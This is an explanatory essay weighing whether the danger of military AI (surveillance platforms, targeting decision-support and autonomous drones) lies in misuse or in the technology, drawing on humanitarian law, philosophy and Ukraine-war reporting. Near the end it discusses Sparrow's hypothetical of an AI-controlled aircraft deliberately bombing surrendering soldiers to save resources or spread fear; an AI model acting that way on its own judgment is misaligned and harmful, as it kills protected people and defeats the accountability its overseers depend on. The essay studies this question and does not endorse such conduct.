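# Military AI and dual-use risk: does the danger lie in misuse or in the technology itself?

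## The three technologies and the question they raise

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does parts of the work of war that people used to do. The debate over its dangers centres on three kinds. AI surveillance platforms gather video, radio signals, phone records and social media posts, and pick out the people, vehicles and movements that an army or security service is looking for. Decision-support systems find, rank or recommend targets for a person to approve. Autonomous drones fly to a target using onboard software that does some or all of the steering and, in some models, chooses the target.

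All three rest on dual-use technology, which serves both civilian and military purposes, or both legitimate and harmful ones. People who work on the subject disagree about where the danger comes from. Some attribute it to misuse risk, the harm that results when someone chooses to use a system wrongly, unlawfully or recklessly. If so, law, training and a disciplined chain of command can contain it. Others hold that part of it is inherent danger, the harm or wrong a system causes even when people use it as intended and mean to obey the law, which better training would not remove.

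The word "AI" causes some of the confusion. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that objections to one type of military system often don't apply to another, and that critics and regulators should name the system they mean. An attack on a single target shows how much these systems differ.

### One target, six steps

Armed forces break an attack into a kill chain, the steps from finding a target to assessing the result. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence lists six steps in *What is the kill chain*: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The U.S. Department of Defense's doctrine in *JP 3-60* (2018) uses the same names for the first five.

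Suppose a lorry-mounted rocket launcher is firing on an army from somewhere in twenty kilometres of farmland, with a village in the middle. The surveillance platform handles the "find" step. Its drones film the fields, and object-recognition software trained on thousands of labelled pictures draws a box around a long vehicle under some trees and gives it a score of 0.83. The score measures only how closely the picture resembles the training examples, so it can't show who is in the cab. To fix the target, the platform works out its coordinates by combining the picture with a radar trace and an intercepted radio call. It then tracks the lorry from one camera to the next as the lorry drives towards the village.

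At the "target" step, a decision-support system puts the lorry on a list with other candidates, ranks it, estimates how many people are nearby and proposes a weapon. An officer approves or rejects the strike. A drone carries out the "engage" step. If jamming cuts its radio link in the last kilometre, terminal guidance (onboard software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight) keeps it on course for the lorry. The surveillance platform then films the wreck, and an analyst assesses whether the army needs to strike again.

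A more autonomous drone could do most of this alone. The army would load it with a profile of a rocket launcher, mark out the farmland on a map and launch it, and the drone would find, fix, track and attack whatever matched. The airframe and camera might be the same, but a person would choose only the kind of lorry and the area, and no longer the particular lorry to attack.

Militaries are drawn to AI mainly for its speed. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, manual coordination between an observer's first sighting and the opening of fire could take 15 to 20 minutes or longer, and AI helps mainly by shortening each step without replacing any of them. Ukrainian developers train recognition software on 5 million labelled frames from combat missions, and the ministry reports that one such program identifies 70% of enemy equipment in real time across more than 100,000 video streams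 a month. The ministry does not report how often the program marks harmless objects as enemy equipment. It states that a person always makes the final decision to engage.

That person may not catch mistakes, because an error can pass from one step to the next. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes the process in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* as a series of algorithms that feed into one another, each with its own flaws. In the farmland example, one wrong box becomes a coordinate, then a track, then a ranked entry on a list. By the time the officer sees it, a single bad picture may look like several pieces of evidence. Khlaaf adds that people tend to accept such recommendations without corroborating them, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

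### Who decides, and what counts as autonomous

Specialists describe the human role by its place in the decision "loop". With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person monitors it and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part in the attack after launch. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), which sets out how the Pentagon uses these terms, classes "fire and forget" missiles as human in the loop because a person picks the target, even though the missiles steer themselves towards it.

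An autonomous weapon system is most commonly defined as a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The person who activates it may not know which target it will strike, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The definition excludes many military drones, because a pilot controls them throughout, and includes some weapons that contain no AI.

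Four devices show how broadly the word "autonomous" can be applied. A landmine kills without anyone's approval, so very broad definitions include it, although the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes mines. The Phalanx gun on a warship fires at incoming missiles under its own control, because they arrive too fast for a sailor to approve each burst. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) notes that the United States and other countries have fielded systems of this kind for decades. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds a target. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, explains that the Harpy scans for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence signals, dives on a match and aborts if the radar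 goes silent. The last device is a drone with target lock. Its pilot marks a vehicle on the video feed, and the software tracks it during the final approach. Journalists sometimes call this drone autonomous, although the pilot selected the target.

Governments negotiate on lethal autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which works by consensus. They came closer to a shared wording on 4 September 2026, when the CCW's expert group adopted a description of a lethal autonomous weapon system: weapons and technological components, operating together, that are capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. The group's chair explained, in a United Nations meeting transcript, that a system fits the description if it has these capabilities, whatever its designers built it for. The chair also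 explained that people have chosen the targets if they pick out a specific group, such as one particular formation, but that the system still counts as autonomous if they name only a category and the machine decides which objects belong to it.

That distinction helps classify some hard cases. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes an American missile designed to release six submunitions over a group of armoured vehicles that people had selected. Each submunition would then pick its own vehicle from the group. On the chair's reading, people chose those targets, so the missile is not autonomous. Harpy works from a category of target, so it is autonomous. A drone with target lock is not autonomous if it can only follow the vehicle it was given. If its software can also hunt for a new vehicle by itself, that capability would seem to make it autonomous even if pilots never use it.

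Sari doubts that the wording will work. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), he observes that in a modern network one sensor may spot a target, a separate program may validate it, and any of several weapons may fire, in combinations that change from hour to hour. Read literally, the text could make a surveillance platform part of a weapon simply because its data might feed one. Decision-support systems fall outside the usual definition because a person decides, but SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that some people argue they raise the same legal and humanitarian concerns.

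### The shared parts

None of the components in the farmland example is exclusively military.

| Part | Civilian use | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Phones, film-making, crop surveys | Films the fields and guides the drone |
| Object recognition | Driver assistance, photo sorting | Marks the lorry as a probable launcher |
| Small onboard computer | Robots, hobby drones | Runs terminal guidance without a radio link |
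| Data fusion | Shipping and traffic control | Joins picture, radar trace and radio call |
| Language model | Drafting and summarising text | Condenses intercepted messages for the officer |

Commercial products already combine several of these parts. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a platform from the American software company Palantir that collects data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media. It runs recognition software on the data and lets users ask questions in plain English. Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, built its database by copying photographs from the internet. It claims to have 10 billion images, 2 billion of them from Russian social media, and has offered its service to Ukraine. The same search could identify a dead soldier, a spy at a checkpoint or a protester in a crowd.

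Project Maven brought this overlap to public attention. The US Department of Defense founded it in April 2017, under Deputy Secretary Robert Work, to apply image recognition to military intelligence, including drone video. Google took part under a contract worth roughly $9 million, but employees protested, and in 2018 the company announced that it would not renew. Palantir took over, and the project grew into the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to combine intelligence and to propose and manage targets. The programme continued without Google, which is evidence that companies acting alone cannot keep the technology out of war, though it leaves open whether the use that Google's employees objected to was a bad one.

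GPS began as a defence project and moved into civilian life, but AI is mostly moving the other way. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) points out that most of the interesting advances in AI happen in commercial firms whose developers do not have battlefields in mind. Arms control experts therefore struggle to anticipate military uses, and armies struggle to predict how a civilian model will behave in combat. Controls on the parts themselves would affect farmers and film crews as well as soldiers.

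### Misuse, accidents and structure

Dual use naturally raises concerns about bad actors, but harm can also arise in other ways. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) start with the two categories then common in AI policy, misuse and accidents. Misuse is the unethical use of a system, most clearly when the intent is malicious. In an accident, the system behaves in a way nobody intended. In the farmland example, an officer who approves the strike knowing that the lorry is beside a full school is misusing the system. It is an accident if the software mistakes a load of drainage pipes for rocket tubes.

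Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that both categories cover only the last link in a chain of causes and so miss structural risk, which is harm that no single user intends and that arises from incentives, speed, competition or wide adoption. Their example is the European railway system of 1914. According to one well-known account, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, which helped to start and widen a war that many of them saw as defensive. Historians still dispute that account, but it shows how a technology could do great damage while working as designed. Under the test Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose, the cause of a risk is structural if changing one person's behaviour would not reduce the risk much.

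An apparent accident can also have structural causes. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision software, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. At the time, the company's new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

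Armies face the same pressure. Work, the official behind Project Maven, said that the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed. Two armies that each reason this way could both cut the time their officers have for checking, without either one breaking a rule. Structural risk therefore doesn't fit neatly under either misuse or the technology itself, because it depends on what the technology makes possible, but governments could in principle reduce it by agreeing to hold back.

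### What "inherent" can mean

People who call the danger inherent may mean any of three things, and each calls for different evidence.

They may mean that a weapon is unlawful by nature, so that no commander could use it legally. For an autonomous weapon, they would have to show that it cannot comply with the law of war in any setting, even a stretch of sea with only warships on it.

People who say the danger lies in the technology itself may mean that it is wrong in principle for a machine to select a human being for death. They can accept that the machine makes fewer mistakes than a soldier and still object, so accuracy figures do not refute their view. Some also worry about a responsibility gap, in which no person can fairly be blamed for a wrongful harm.

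Or they may mean that the system is hazardous in normal use. It may have lawful uses and not be wrong in itself, but still cause harm at some regular rate when careful people operate it as intended, for example because tired officers trust its rankings. That rate can be measured, and better design or slower procedures might reduce it. The two camps are closest on this meaning, since a person who blames "use" and a person who blames "the technology" could both be describing a tired officer who trusts the system's rankings.

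### The legal version of the divide

International humanitarian law, the law of war, distinguishes a bad weapon from a bad use. It rests on three duties. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military targets. Under the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, an object is a military target only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible care, including verifying the target.

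Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, applies these duties to indiscriminate attacks. Under the text reproduced in Crimes of War's *Art 51*, an attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective. The fault then lies in how the weapon is used, since a soldier can commit this offence with an ordinary rifle. An attack can also be indiscriminate because of the weapon itself, if the weapon cannot be directed at a military objective or its effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The ICRC's *Rule 12*, from the Red Cross study of customary law, treats the same definition as binding in both civil wars and wars between states.

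Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to look for both faults early, through a weapons review. A state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether its use would be prohibited "in some or all circumstances". Buchan (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that this is one of the few rules of humanitarian law that apply in peacetime. A finding of "all" rules the weapon out, while "some" leads to limits on where and how soldiers may use it. Few weapons fall under "all", according to Diakonia, a Swedish organisation that teaches this law. Nathan Wood argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) that the duty of distinction likewise restricts autonomous weapons only in some circumstances and cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. Surveillance and decision-support software may escape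 review because it is unclear when it counts as a weapon or a means of warfare.

The duty to verify targets makes it harder to separate a weapon from its use. Writing for the Lieber Institute, Sari splits that duty into four tasks: gather information about the target, judge how reliable it is, decide whether that type of object is a lawful target, and confirm that the object about to be hit is of that type. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not settle whether the vehicle on the screen is a launcher or, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van. When a person picks the target, people can finish all four tasks before launch. With Harpy, people decide in advance that active hostile radars are lawful targets, build the signal library and set the confidence that a match must reach, but the weapon has to do the rest in flight.

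The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which watches over the Geneva Conventions, holds that people must make these legal judgements and cannot delegate them to a machine. Whoever activates the weapon must therefore be satisfied at that moment that every strike it might make will be lawful, which is why the ICRC wants tight limits on targets, area and duration. Sari responds that there is no specific object to judge yet at activation. He argues that the ICRC's position, taken to its conclusion, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which the ICRC itself does not maintain. He proposes instead to let the machine perform part of the check if its behaviour is predictable enough, or to program it to break off whenever civilians or civilian property are at risk. He concedes that the second option would make the weapon much less useful. Diplomats usually discuss this problem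 in terms of meaningful human control, the standard that people must have enough understanding, time and power over an attack to be responsible for it.

### Five disputes about facts

Legal argument cannot settle how these systems behave in the field, and the two camps read the record differently on five points. The first is how reliably a drone can tell a launcher from a farm lorry through smoke, camouflage and jamming. The second is civilian harm, particularly whether AI-assisted targeting has made strikes more careful or mainly more numerous. The third is whether humans remain in control when an officer has seconds to approve what software proposes. The fourth is whether an agency that bought a surveillance platform to find enemy fighters will also use it on journalists and protesters. The fifth is how quickly cheap civilian parts will spread these capabilities to many more states and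 armed groups, and how far their rivalry will then weaken restraint among those who had shown it.

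## The case that the danger lies in how the systems are used

People who think the danger lies in how military AI is used, not in the technology itself, make four independent arguments. Some philosophers argue that tools have no values of their own. Military lawyers argue that the law already governs every attack, whatever the weapon. Some roboticists expect machines to follow that law better than frightened or angry soldiers do. Some computer scientists argue that whether an AI system is safe depends on the setting. Ukrainians add a fifth argument, that a country fighting for survival has no choice but to use the technology.

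### Neutral tools

The first argument is familiar from the slogan "guns don't kill, people kill", which the philosopher Joseph Pitt used as the title of a detailed defence in 2014. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs Pitt's reasoning in two steps. First, if artefacts contained values in any serious sense, people could identify those values by examining the artefacts. Second, people who examine artefacts find only materials and measurements. Pitt imagines someone searching a bridge's blueprint for a value and finding only a number for its height. He defines a value as an endorsement that motivates people to act, so on his account the cruelty of a weapon belongs to whoever commissions, builds or fires it.

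Pitt picked a bridge because of a famous counterexample. In 1980 the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that artefacts can favour some social arrangements over others. He said that the planner Robert Moses built the overpasses on Long Island's parkways too low for buses, so that Black New Yorkers who depended on public transport could not reach the beaches. The bridges would have had this effect whether or not any bus driver or traffic officer shared Moses's views. Historians dispute the story. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, points out that the dispute hardly matters to the philosophy, because Pitt claims that artefacts *cannot* embody values, and even an imaginary counterexample would refute that claim. Heyndels thinks Pitt is wrong to describe artefacts as mere physical objects, because that description leaves out what people make them to do, which is what makes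 them artefacts.

Miller proposes that an artefact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and has those features for no other good reason. By this test, the camera and small computer on an attack drone are neutral, because film crews and hobbyists have good reasons to want the same parts. There is no comparable reason to train a recognition model on pictures of enemy armour and connect it to a warhead, so that model does embody a value. Pitt's thesis therefore fits the components of military AI much better than the finished weapons. Surveillance and decision-support platforms fall somewhere in between, since shipping companies also buy data-fusion software.

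The philosopher David Morrow argues that technologies are not always neutral because they make some options easier or harder to choose, as John Danaher explains in a post for the IEET, an institute for technology ethics. A drone that needs no pilot makes another attack easier, so commanders may order more attacks even if no commander has become crueller. Morrow's argument doesn't depend on where values are located, so Pitt's search for values in a blueprint doesn't answer it.

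Bächle and Bareis make a much stronger claim in *AI isn't a dual-use technology, it is inherently violent*. They argue that general-purpose AI has uses nobody can fully predict, and that these open-ended abilities have long been used in weapons. They also argue that machine autonomy splits violence into automated steps, from identifying an enemy to attacking, that no longer need a person. Yet they grant that the same technologies serve medicine and education, and they write mostly of a violent "potential", which Pitt could accept. Unpredictable uses make a technology hard to govern, but they don't make it violent. Their point about automated steps is better, but it applies to a targeting system that somebody chose to assemble, not to a translation app.

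Pitt grants that engineers weigh cost against safety, but he argues that people bring values to every decision, so calling the product value-laden adds nothing. He also argues that blaming the machine lets its user escape responsibility. Miller replies that arms dealers escape responsibility in the same way when they call their goods neutral. He cites Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who wrote that he had exploited technicians' blind devotion to work they saw as morally neutral.

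The strong form of the neutrality thesis is probably false, but the case for blaming use does not depend on it. People who blame use can accept that designs favour some outcomes and still argue that people choose the designs. They can also support regulating more than the person who fires. The ICRC (2026) warns that, as experience with other weapons has shown, states and armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse autonomous weapons that target people. Someone who blames every such harm on a bad user could still want fewer of these weapons to exist.

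### A law that already covers every attack

Military lawyers reach a similar conclusion on legal grounds. In 2012 Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, arguing that they could not meet the standards of humanitarian law. Schmitt (2013) replied in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that the organisation had confused weapons that are unlawful in themselves with lawful weapons used unlawfully.

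Schmitt, who then chaired the international law department at the US Naval War College, illustrates the difference with the Scud missiles Iraq launched in the 1990–91 Gulf War. They were so inaccurate that firing them towards cities was plainly unlawful, even though the cities contained military targets. Iraq could lawfully have fired the same missiles at troops in open desert. By the same logic, an autonomous weapon that can't tell a tank from a bus may be lawful against a tank formation in a remote desert, if the army can confine it there through its range, programming or a time limit. If engineers designed that weapon for cities, where fighters and civilians mix, it would be unlawful in itself.

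Schmitt also accuses the critics of a double standard. Fighters have disguised themselves as civilians for centuries and sometimes fool human soldiers, but nobody calls the soldiers' weapons indiscriminate for that reason. Human pilots also routinely fire at aircraft they cannot see. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* also argues that critics define autonomous weapons too broadly.

The United States defended this position in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General. It compared the software in a weapon to the fuel in a rocket. The law of war governs how people use the rocket, whether its fuel is solid or liquid. On this view, legal duties bind states and people, so the commander must judge proportionality and nobody has to prove that a machine can. A commander may rely on an autonomous function only in good faith and with due diligence. Whether that reliance is lawful may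 depend on how well the function is expected to perform, what the alternatives are and how urgent the situation is. American officials also fear that a ban would leave armies with "dumb" weapons that endanger civilians more.

Israel has likewise told the UN that such weapons may serve both military necessity and humanitarian considerations. Russia also opposes new binding rules, ThePrint reports, arguing that existing law is enough. The Pentagon has taken the same position with its suppliers, insisting on "any lawful use" of the AI models it buys.

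One weakness of the argument appears in the American submission itself, which describes autonomous weapons as "fundamentally different from other weapons" because people can rely on them to select targets. If so, the comparison with rocket fuel is misleading, since changing the fuel does not change who picks the target. American officials respond to this difference with extra testing, training and high-level approval. They and six allies have also drafted articles that would forbid autonomous weapons designed to target civilians, or to carry out attacks for which no commander would be responsible. They therefore accept some prohibitions on design, but oppose a ban on letting machines select targets.

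The second weak point is the legal rule on doubt, which requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if uncertainty about the person's status would make a reasonable attacker hesitate. Schmitt concedes that a threshold based on human reasonableness is hard to translate into software. The rule applies to autonomous attacks, but a commander who approved a category of target an hour earlier can't hesitate over a person whom only the drone has detected.

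A law can also apply without restraining anyone. Schmitt himself writes that soldiers often use lawful weapons unlawfully. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani warn that the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" could become a formality when software produces targets faster than officers can check them. They base this warning on reports about Israel's targeting in Gaza, though they note that Israeli systems and rules differ from American ones. They propose adding minimum review procedures and stricter control for high-risk functions.

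American officials share part of this worry. The 2024 submission notes that an operator who presses a button by reflex exercises little judgment, however much control the button gives. In March 2026 the American delegation in Geneva rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Officials defend the distinction with the example of an Air Force system that takes over an aircraft when it is about to hit the ground and returns control afterwards. The pilot has less control for a few seconds but is more likely to survive, as he wants to. The example works for flying but applies less well to targeting, because every pilot wants to avoid the ground, whereas officers may disagree about whether a particular person is a lawful target.

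### Soldiers as the standard of comparison

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, is convinced that robots can behave better in battle than real soldiers do, though he does not expect them to behave perfectly. He relies heavily on a US Army survey of soldiers and marines deployed to Iraq, published in 2006. About 10% reported mistreating civilians, which included damaging property needlessly. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect, and 17% would have treated all of them as insurgents. 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Angry respondents were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians.

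Arkin gives several reasons why a machine might do better than a human soldier. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target, while a frightened soldier may shoot first. It doesn't feel anger, as a soldier might after a friend's death. It can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. It could also watch the soldiers around it and report their crimes, which might deter some of them.

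Arkin and Schmitt both cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's computers correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. Psychologists use the term "scenario fulfilment" for the way people under stress fit new information to the story they already expect. Schmitt adds the case of two American fighter pilots who flew past two US Army helicopters over Iraq in 1994 for a close look, mistook them for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down.

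These cases show that people make terrible mistakes, but Arkin had no matching figures for robots in combat. He called his work preliminary and listed the remaining problems, including how to turn the laws of war into rules a machine can apply, how to recognise a combatant and how to assign responsibility. Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor who has made a similar case more recently, reports in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) that his critics find him too optimistic about technology. Arkin is open to the same criticism, since much of his argument depends on sensors and software that did not yet exist.

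Robots lack mercy as well as anger. Human Rights Watch warned that a dictator could send them against his own people without fearing that they would change sides. Schmitt answered that emotions have caused atrocities as well as restrained them, and pointed to Rwanda and the Balkans. Both points are true, but they concern different crimes. Arkin reproduces a list of reasons why people kill civilians in war. Some, such as revenge and recklessness, are failures of self-control that a robot might avoid. Others, such as ethnic cleansing and the punishment of a population, are policies. A robot would carry out such a policy unless someone had programmed it to refuse, and the government that gave the order would probably control the programming.

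Arkin's argument is also hard to reconcile with Pitt's. Arkin concludes that something must restrain the technology itself, beyond the limits of the people who use it. If engineers can build compliance with the law into a weapon, they can also leave it out, so part of the danger depends on the design.

The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes existing systems that detect civilians passing through an area, recognise the symbols that mark humanitarian sites and pause an attack when they find either. American officials say that better information also gives commanders time to wait and watch before they strike. But AI's potential to protect civilians is a poor guide to how armies will use it. According to the Belfer Center, militaries adopt AI for efficiency, accuracy and advantage over their adversaries, and their spending on it roughly doubled between 2022 and 2023, to an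 estimated $9.2 billion. Greater accuracy may spare civilians, but faster strikes can undo that benefit. If AI halved the share of strikes that hit the wrong target but tripled the number of strikes, wrong strikes would rise by half.

After an American missile hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, Iran, in early 2026, killing more than 150 people, many critics blamed AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts. The school stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound that had probably been on an American target list for years. Analysts missed the new walls and separate entrance visible in satellite images. A simple internet search might have saved the children, but analysts either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to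 the database.

The people who blame use have a strong example here, if these mostly unnamed sources are right. Yet the military already had software that compares old and new satellite images for changes. Reviewers would normally have asked for that comparison only if they noticed something odd, and it is unclear whether anyone did. Meanwhile, the Maven Smart System, which cuts hours or days of strike planning to minutes, was part of the routine. Those who blame use can fairly answer that this was a choice about procedure, and that commanders could order the comparison for every target. Commanders also have a legal reason to do so, because they have a duty to take feasible precautions.

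### Safety in the deployment

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fourth argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They hold that safety is a property of a deployment, not of a model. A language model can write a persuasive email without any information about whether the user will send it to customers or to the victims of a fraud. Only the context shows which, so the best defences lie downstream, such as in email filters. Their analysis leaves out military AI, but the reasoning extends to it easily. Recognition software that finds lorries in drone video works the same way whether an aid agency is counting a convoy or an army is choosing what to bomb.

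The Pentagon's procedures follow similar logic. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, and they consider the conditions in which soldiers will use them. The United States notes in its submission that a weapon may suit one environment and not another. The Pentagon also requires monitoring for changes in the surroundings or the data that could cause failures. The Uber crash supports this approach, since engineers had disabled the emergency braking.

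War, however, differs from email in who controls the downstream defences. The email company and the recipient of a phishing message both want to stop it, and they control the filter. When an army launches a drone, the army controls nearly all the safeguards, including the map limits, the review by an officer and the rules of engagement, while the villagers below control none of them. Downstream defences can therefore prevent accidents, but they offer little protection against an army that doesn't want to prevent them.

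Some hazards also stay with a system wherever it is deployed. Schmitt dismissed fears of robots that "go rogue", but he acknowledged a real risk that an enemy or a hacker might seize control of a weapon and turn it on civilians. Commanders can't remove a security flaw in the software by choosing carefully where to use the weapon.

Defenders reply that upstream controls would work even less well. A filter inside a vision model can't identify who is using the model, and limits on shared parts would also affect civilian buyers. This argument is persuasive for general-purpose parts but weaker for complete weapons, whose makers know what their customers intend to do with them and can decide whether to build in limits on area, time and type of target.

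### The argument from necessity

Ukraine's argument is more urgent. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (2026), published by UNITED24 Media, an outlet the Ukrainian government launched, describes relentless pressure to out-innovate Russia, which leads some people to see the ethical debate as a peacetime luxury. The best evidence for this view comes from air defence. With help from AI, cheap interceptor drones succeed up to 95% of the time. They account for nearly 30% of aerial kills and save expensive missiles for other targets. Because they target aircraft, their mistakes are also less likely to kill someone on the ground than those of drones that target people.

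Ukraine's Ministry of Defence prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stage of an interception. Yet a Ukrainian drone engineer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, told *New Scientist* about an attack near Bakhmut two years earlier in which ten quadcopters flew with no link to an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. People who later flew other drones over the area found that the attack had hit a couple of Russian soldiers and a truck. UNITED24 Media notes that his account is the only evidence so far that soldiers have died in an attack of this kind.

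In 2013 Schmitt wrote that no country was contemplating weapons that would hunt people without limits such as an area of operation or a type of target. The quadcopters near Bakhmut may have been limited to an area. If no civilians were there, the attack could be lawful under Schmitt's reasoning about the desert. But Kokhanovskyy's description suggests that civilians were protected only by the choice of where to send the drones, and that nothing would have stopped the drones if that choice was wrong.

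Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat will use whatever means it can, and that international law will always clash with that to some extent. This prediction is plausible, and it weakens the wider case that law and command can contain the danger, because it implies that they will fail when armies are most desperate. Any government that fears defeat, including Russia's, can also claim to face an existential threat. Military lawyers reasonably reply that the law of war already balances military necessity against humanity, so a desperate army may use new weapons but must still meet its duties to civilians. This answers the legal point, but it doesn't show whether desperate armies will comply.

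### What would count against this view

Evidence could contradict the claim that law, training and command can contain the danger. The clearest such evidence would be a well-trained force with clear rules and honest intentions that kept hitting civilians by mistake, even after better training and slower procedures. A single massacre by a brutal commander would prove little, since both sides of the debate expect that from brutal commanders.

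Investigations of wrongful strikes would also help show whether the danger lies in use or in the technology. Sources on the Minab strike were able to point to people who missed a wall and a public listing. If investigators of other strikes repeatedly found that everyone had acted reasonably on what the software showed them, the case for blaming use would weaken.

Researchers need to test Arkin's claim directly by having soldiers and machines judge the same scenes, with the same smoke and disguised fighters, and counting the wrongful decisions to fire. If the machines did worse than tired soldiers, that would refute his claim for that setting. Better results would support it only if armies bought the cautious version and kept its safeguards on even when the safeguards slowed an attack.

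The war in Ukraine will test whether armies can restrain their own use of these systems. If Ukraine's ministry keeps a person in the final decision through the hardest months of the war, and punishes units that remove that person, the case that command can contain the danger will be much stronger. If units ignore the rule, or the ministry drops it and other armies follow, then good rules written by well-meaning officials will have failed.

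## The case that the danger lies in handing lethal decisions to machines

People who blame the technology itself hold that it is harmful or wrong to hand a machine the decision to kill a person, even when the officers are careful and the target is lawful. No ministry could answer that objection by behaving well. People who trust command to contain the danger see it differently. If Ukraine's ministry dropped its own rule after a hard winter, they could still say that a stricter ministry would have kept it.

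In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017) separates the question of whether machines can choose targets as well as soldiers do from the question of whether they should hold the power of life and death at all, however well they choose. Heyns, a South African law professor, had raised the subject at the UN in 2013 as its investigator of unlawful killings. The Red Cross makes a similar distinction, according to The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018), and concedes that objections about ability depend on assumptions about the technology. Better engineering could overcome those objections. Critics who want a permanent ban therefore need at least one sound argument of principle.

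### Who answers for a machine's crime

The best-known argument concerns blame. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007), a philosopher at Monash University, imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The AI does this deliberately and without malfunctioning, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources or because a massacre would frighten other enemy soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when the pilot is a machine.

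He argues that an army fights justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the people it kills, and that nobody can fairly be held responsible when a truly autonomous weapon kills. He concludes that it is unethical to send such weapons to war.

Sparrow defends the premise about just war mainly as a matter of respect. He argues that an army treats people like vermin if it kills them without anyone answering for it, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for the killing and the reasons for it. If no one is responsible, there is also no one to prosecute to deter future crimes.

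Sparrow defends the other premise by ruling out each party who might be blamed. The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong target, and a machine that learns from experience will make choices they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander ordered the launch, but if the machine really chooses its own targets, that order did not determine what it did. Punishing the machine itself would require that it could suffer in a way that moves other people, and Sparrow doubts that any machine will. If one did, it would be a person in the moral sense, and sending it into battle would no longer spare anyone's life. He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too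 young to bear the blame.

The strongest answer to Sparrow is that the commander is responsible for releasing a weapon without knowing enough about what it would do. Sparrow describes this as the answer armies prefer, and he accepts it for weapons that are merely unreliable. A gunner who fires at long range, for example, takes the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. He thinks holding the commander responsible becomes unjust once the weapon makes real choices. But someone who lets a tiger loose in a market is to blame for the deaths, even though the tiger chooses its victims, because he had control over the cage.

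Sparrow's argument is stronger if the commander had good reason to trust the machine. Suppose engineers had tested the aircraft for years, it had never attacked a surrendering soldier, and the commander had checked that record before launch. Blaming the commander for the massacre would then be unfair, and nobody else is left to blame. But Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is at fault. He objects to weapons whose nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible. If a machine often kills unlawfully, commanders soon have reason to distrust it, and those who keep sending it out are to blame. The responsibility gap is therefore narrow, though an army that launched hundreds of thousands of such machines could still cause many deaths for which nobody is to blame.

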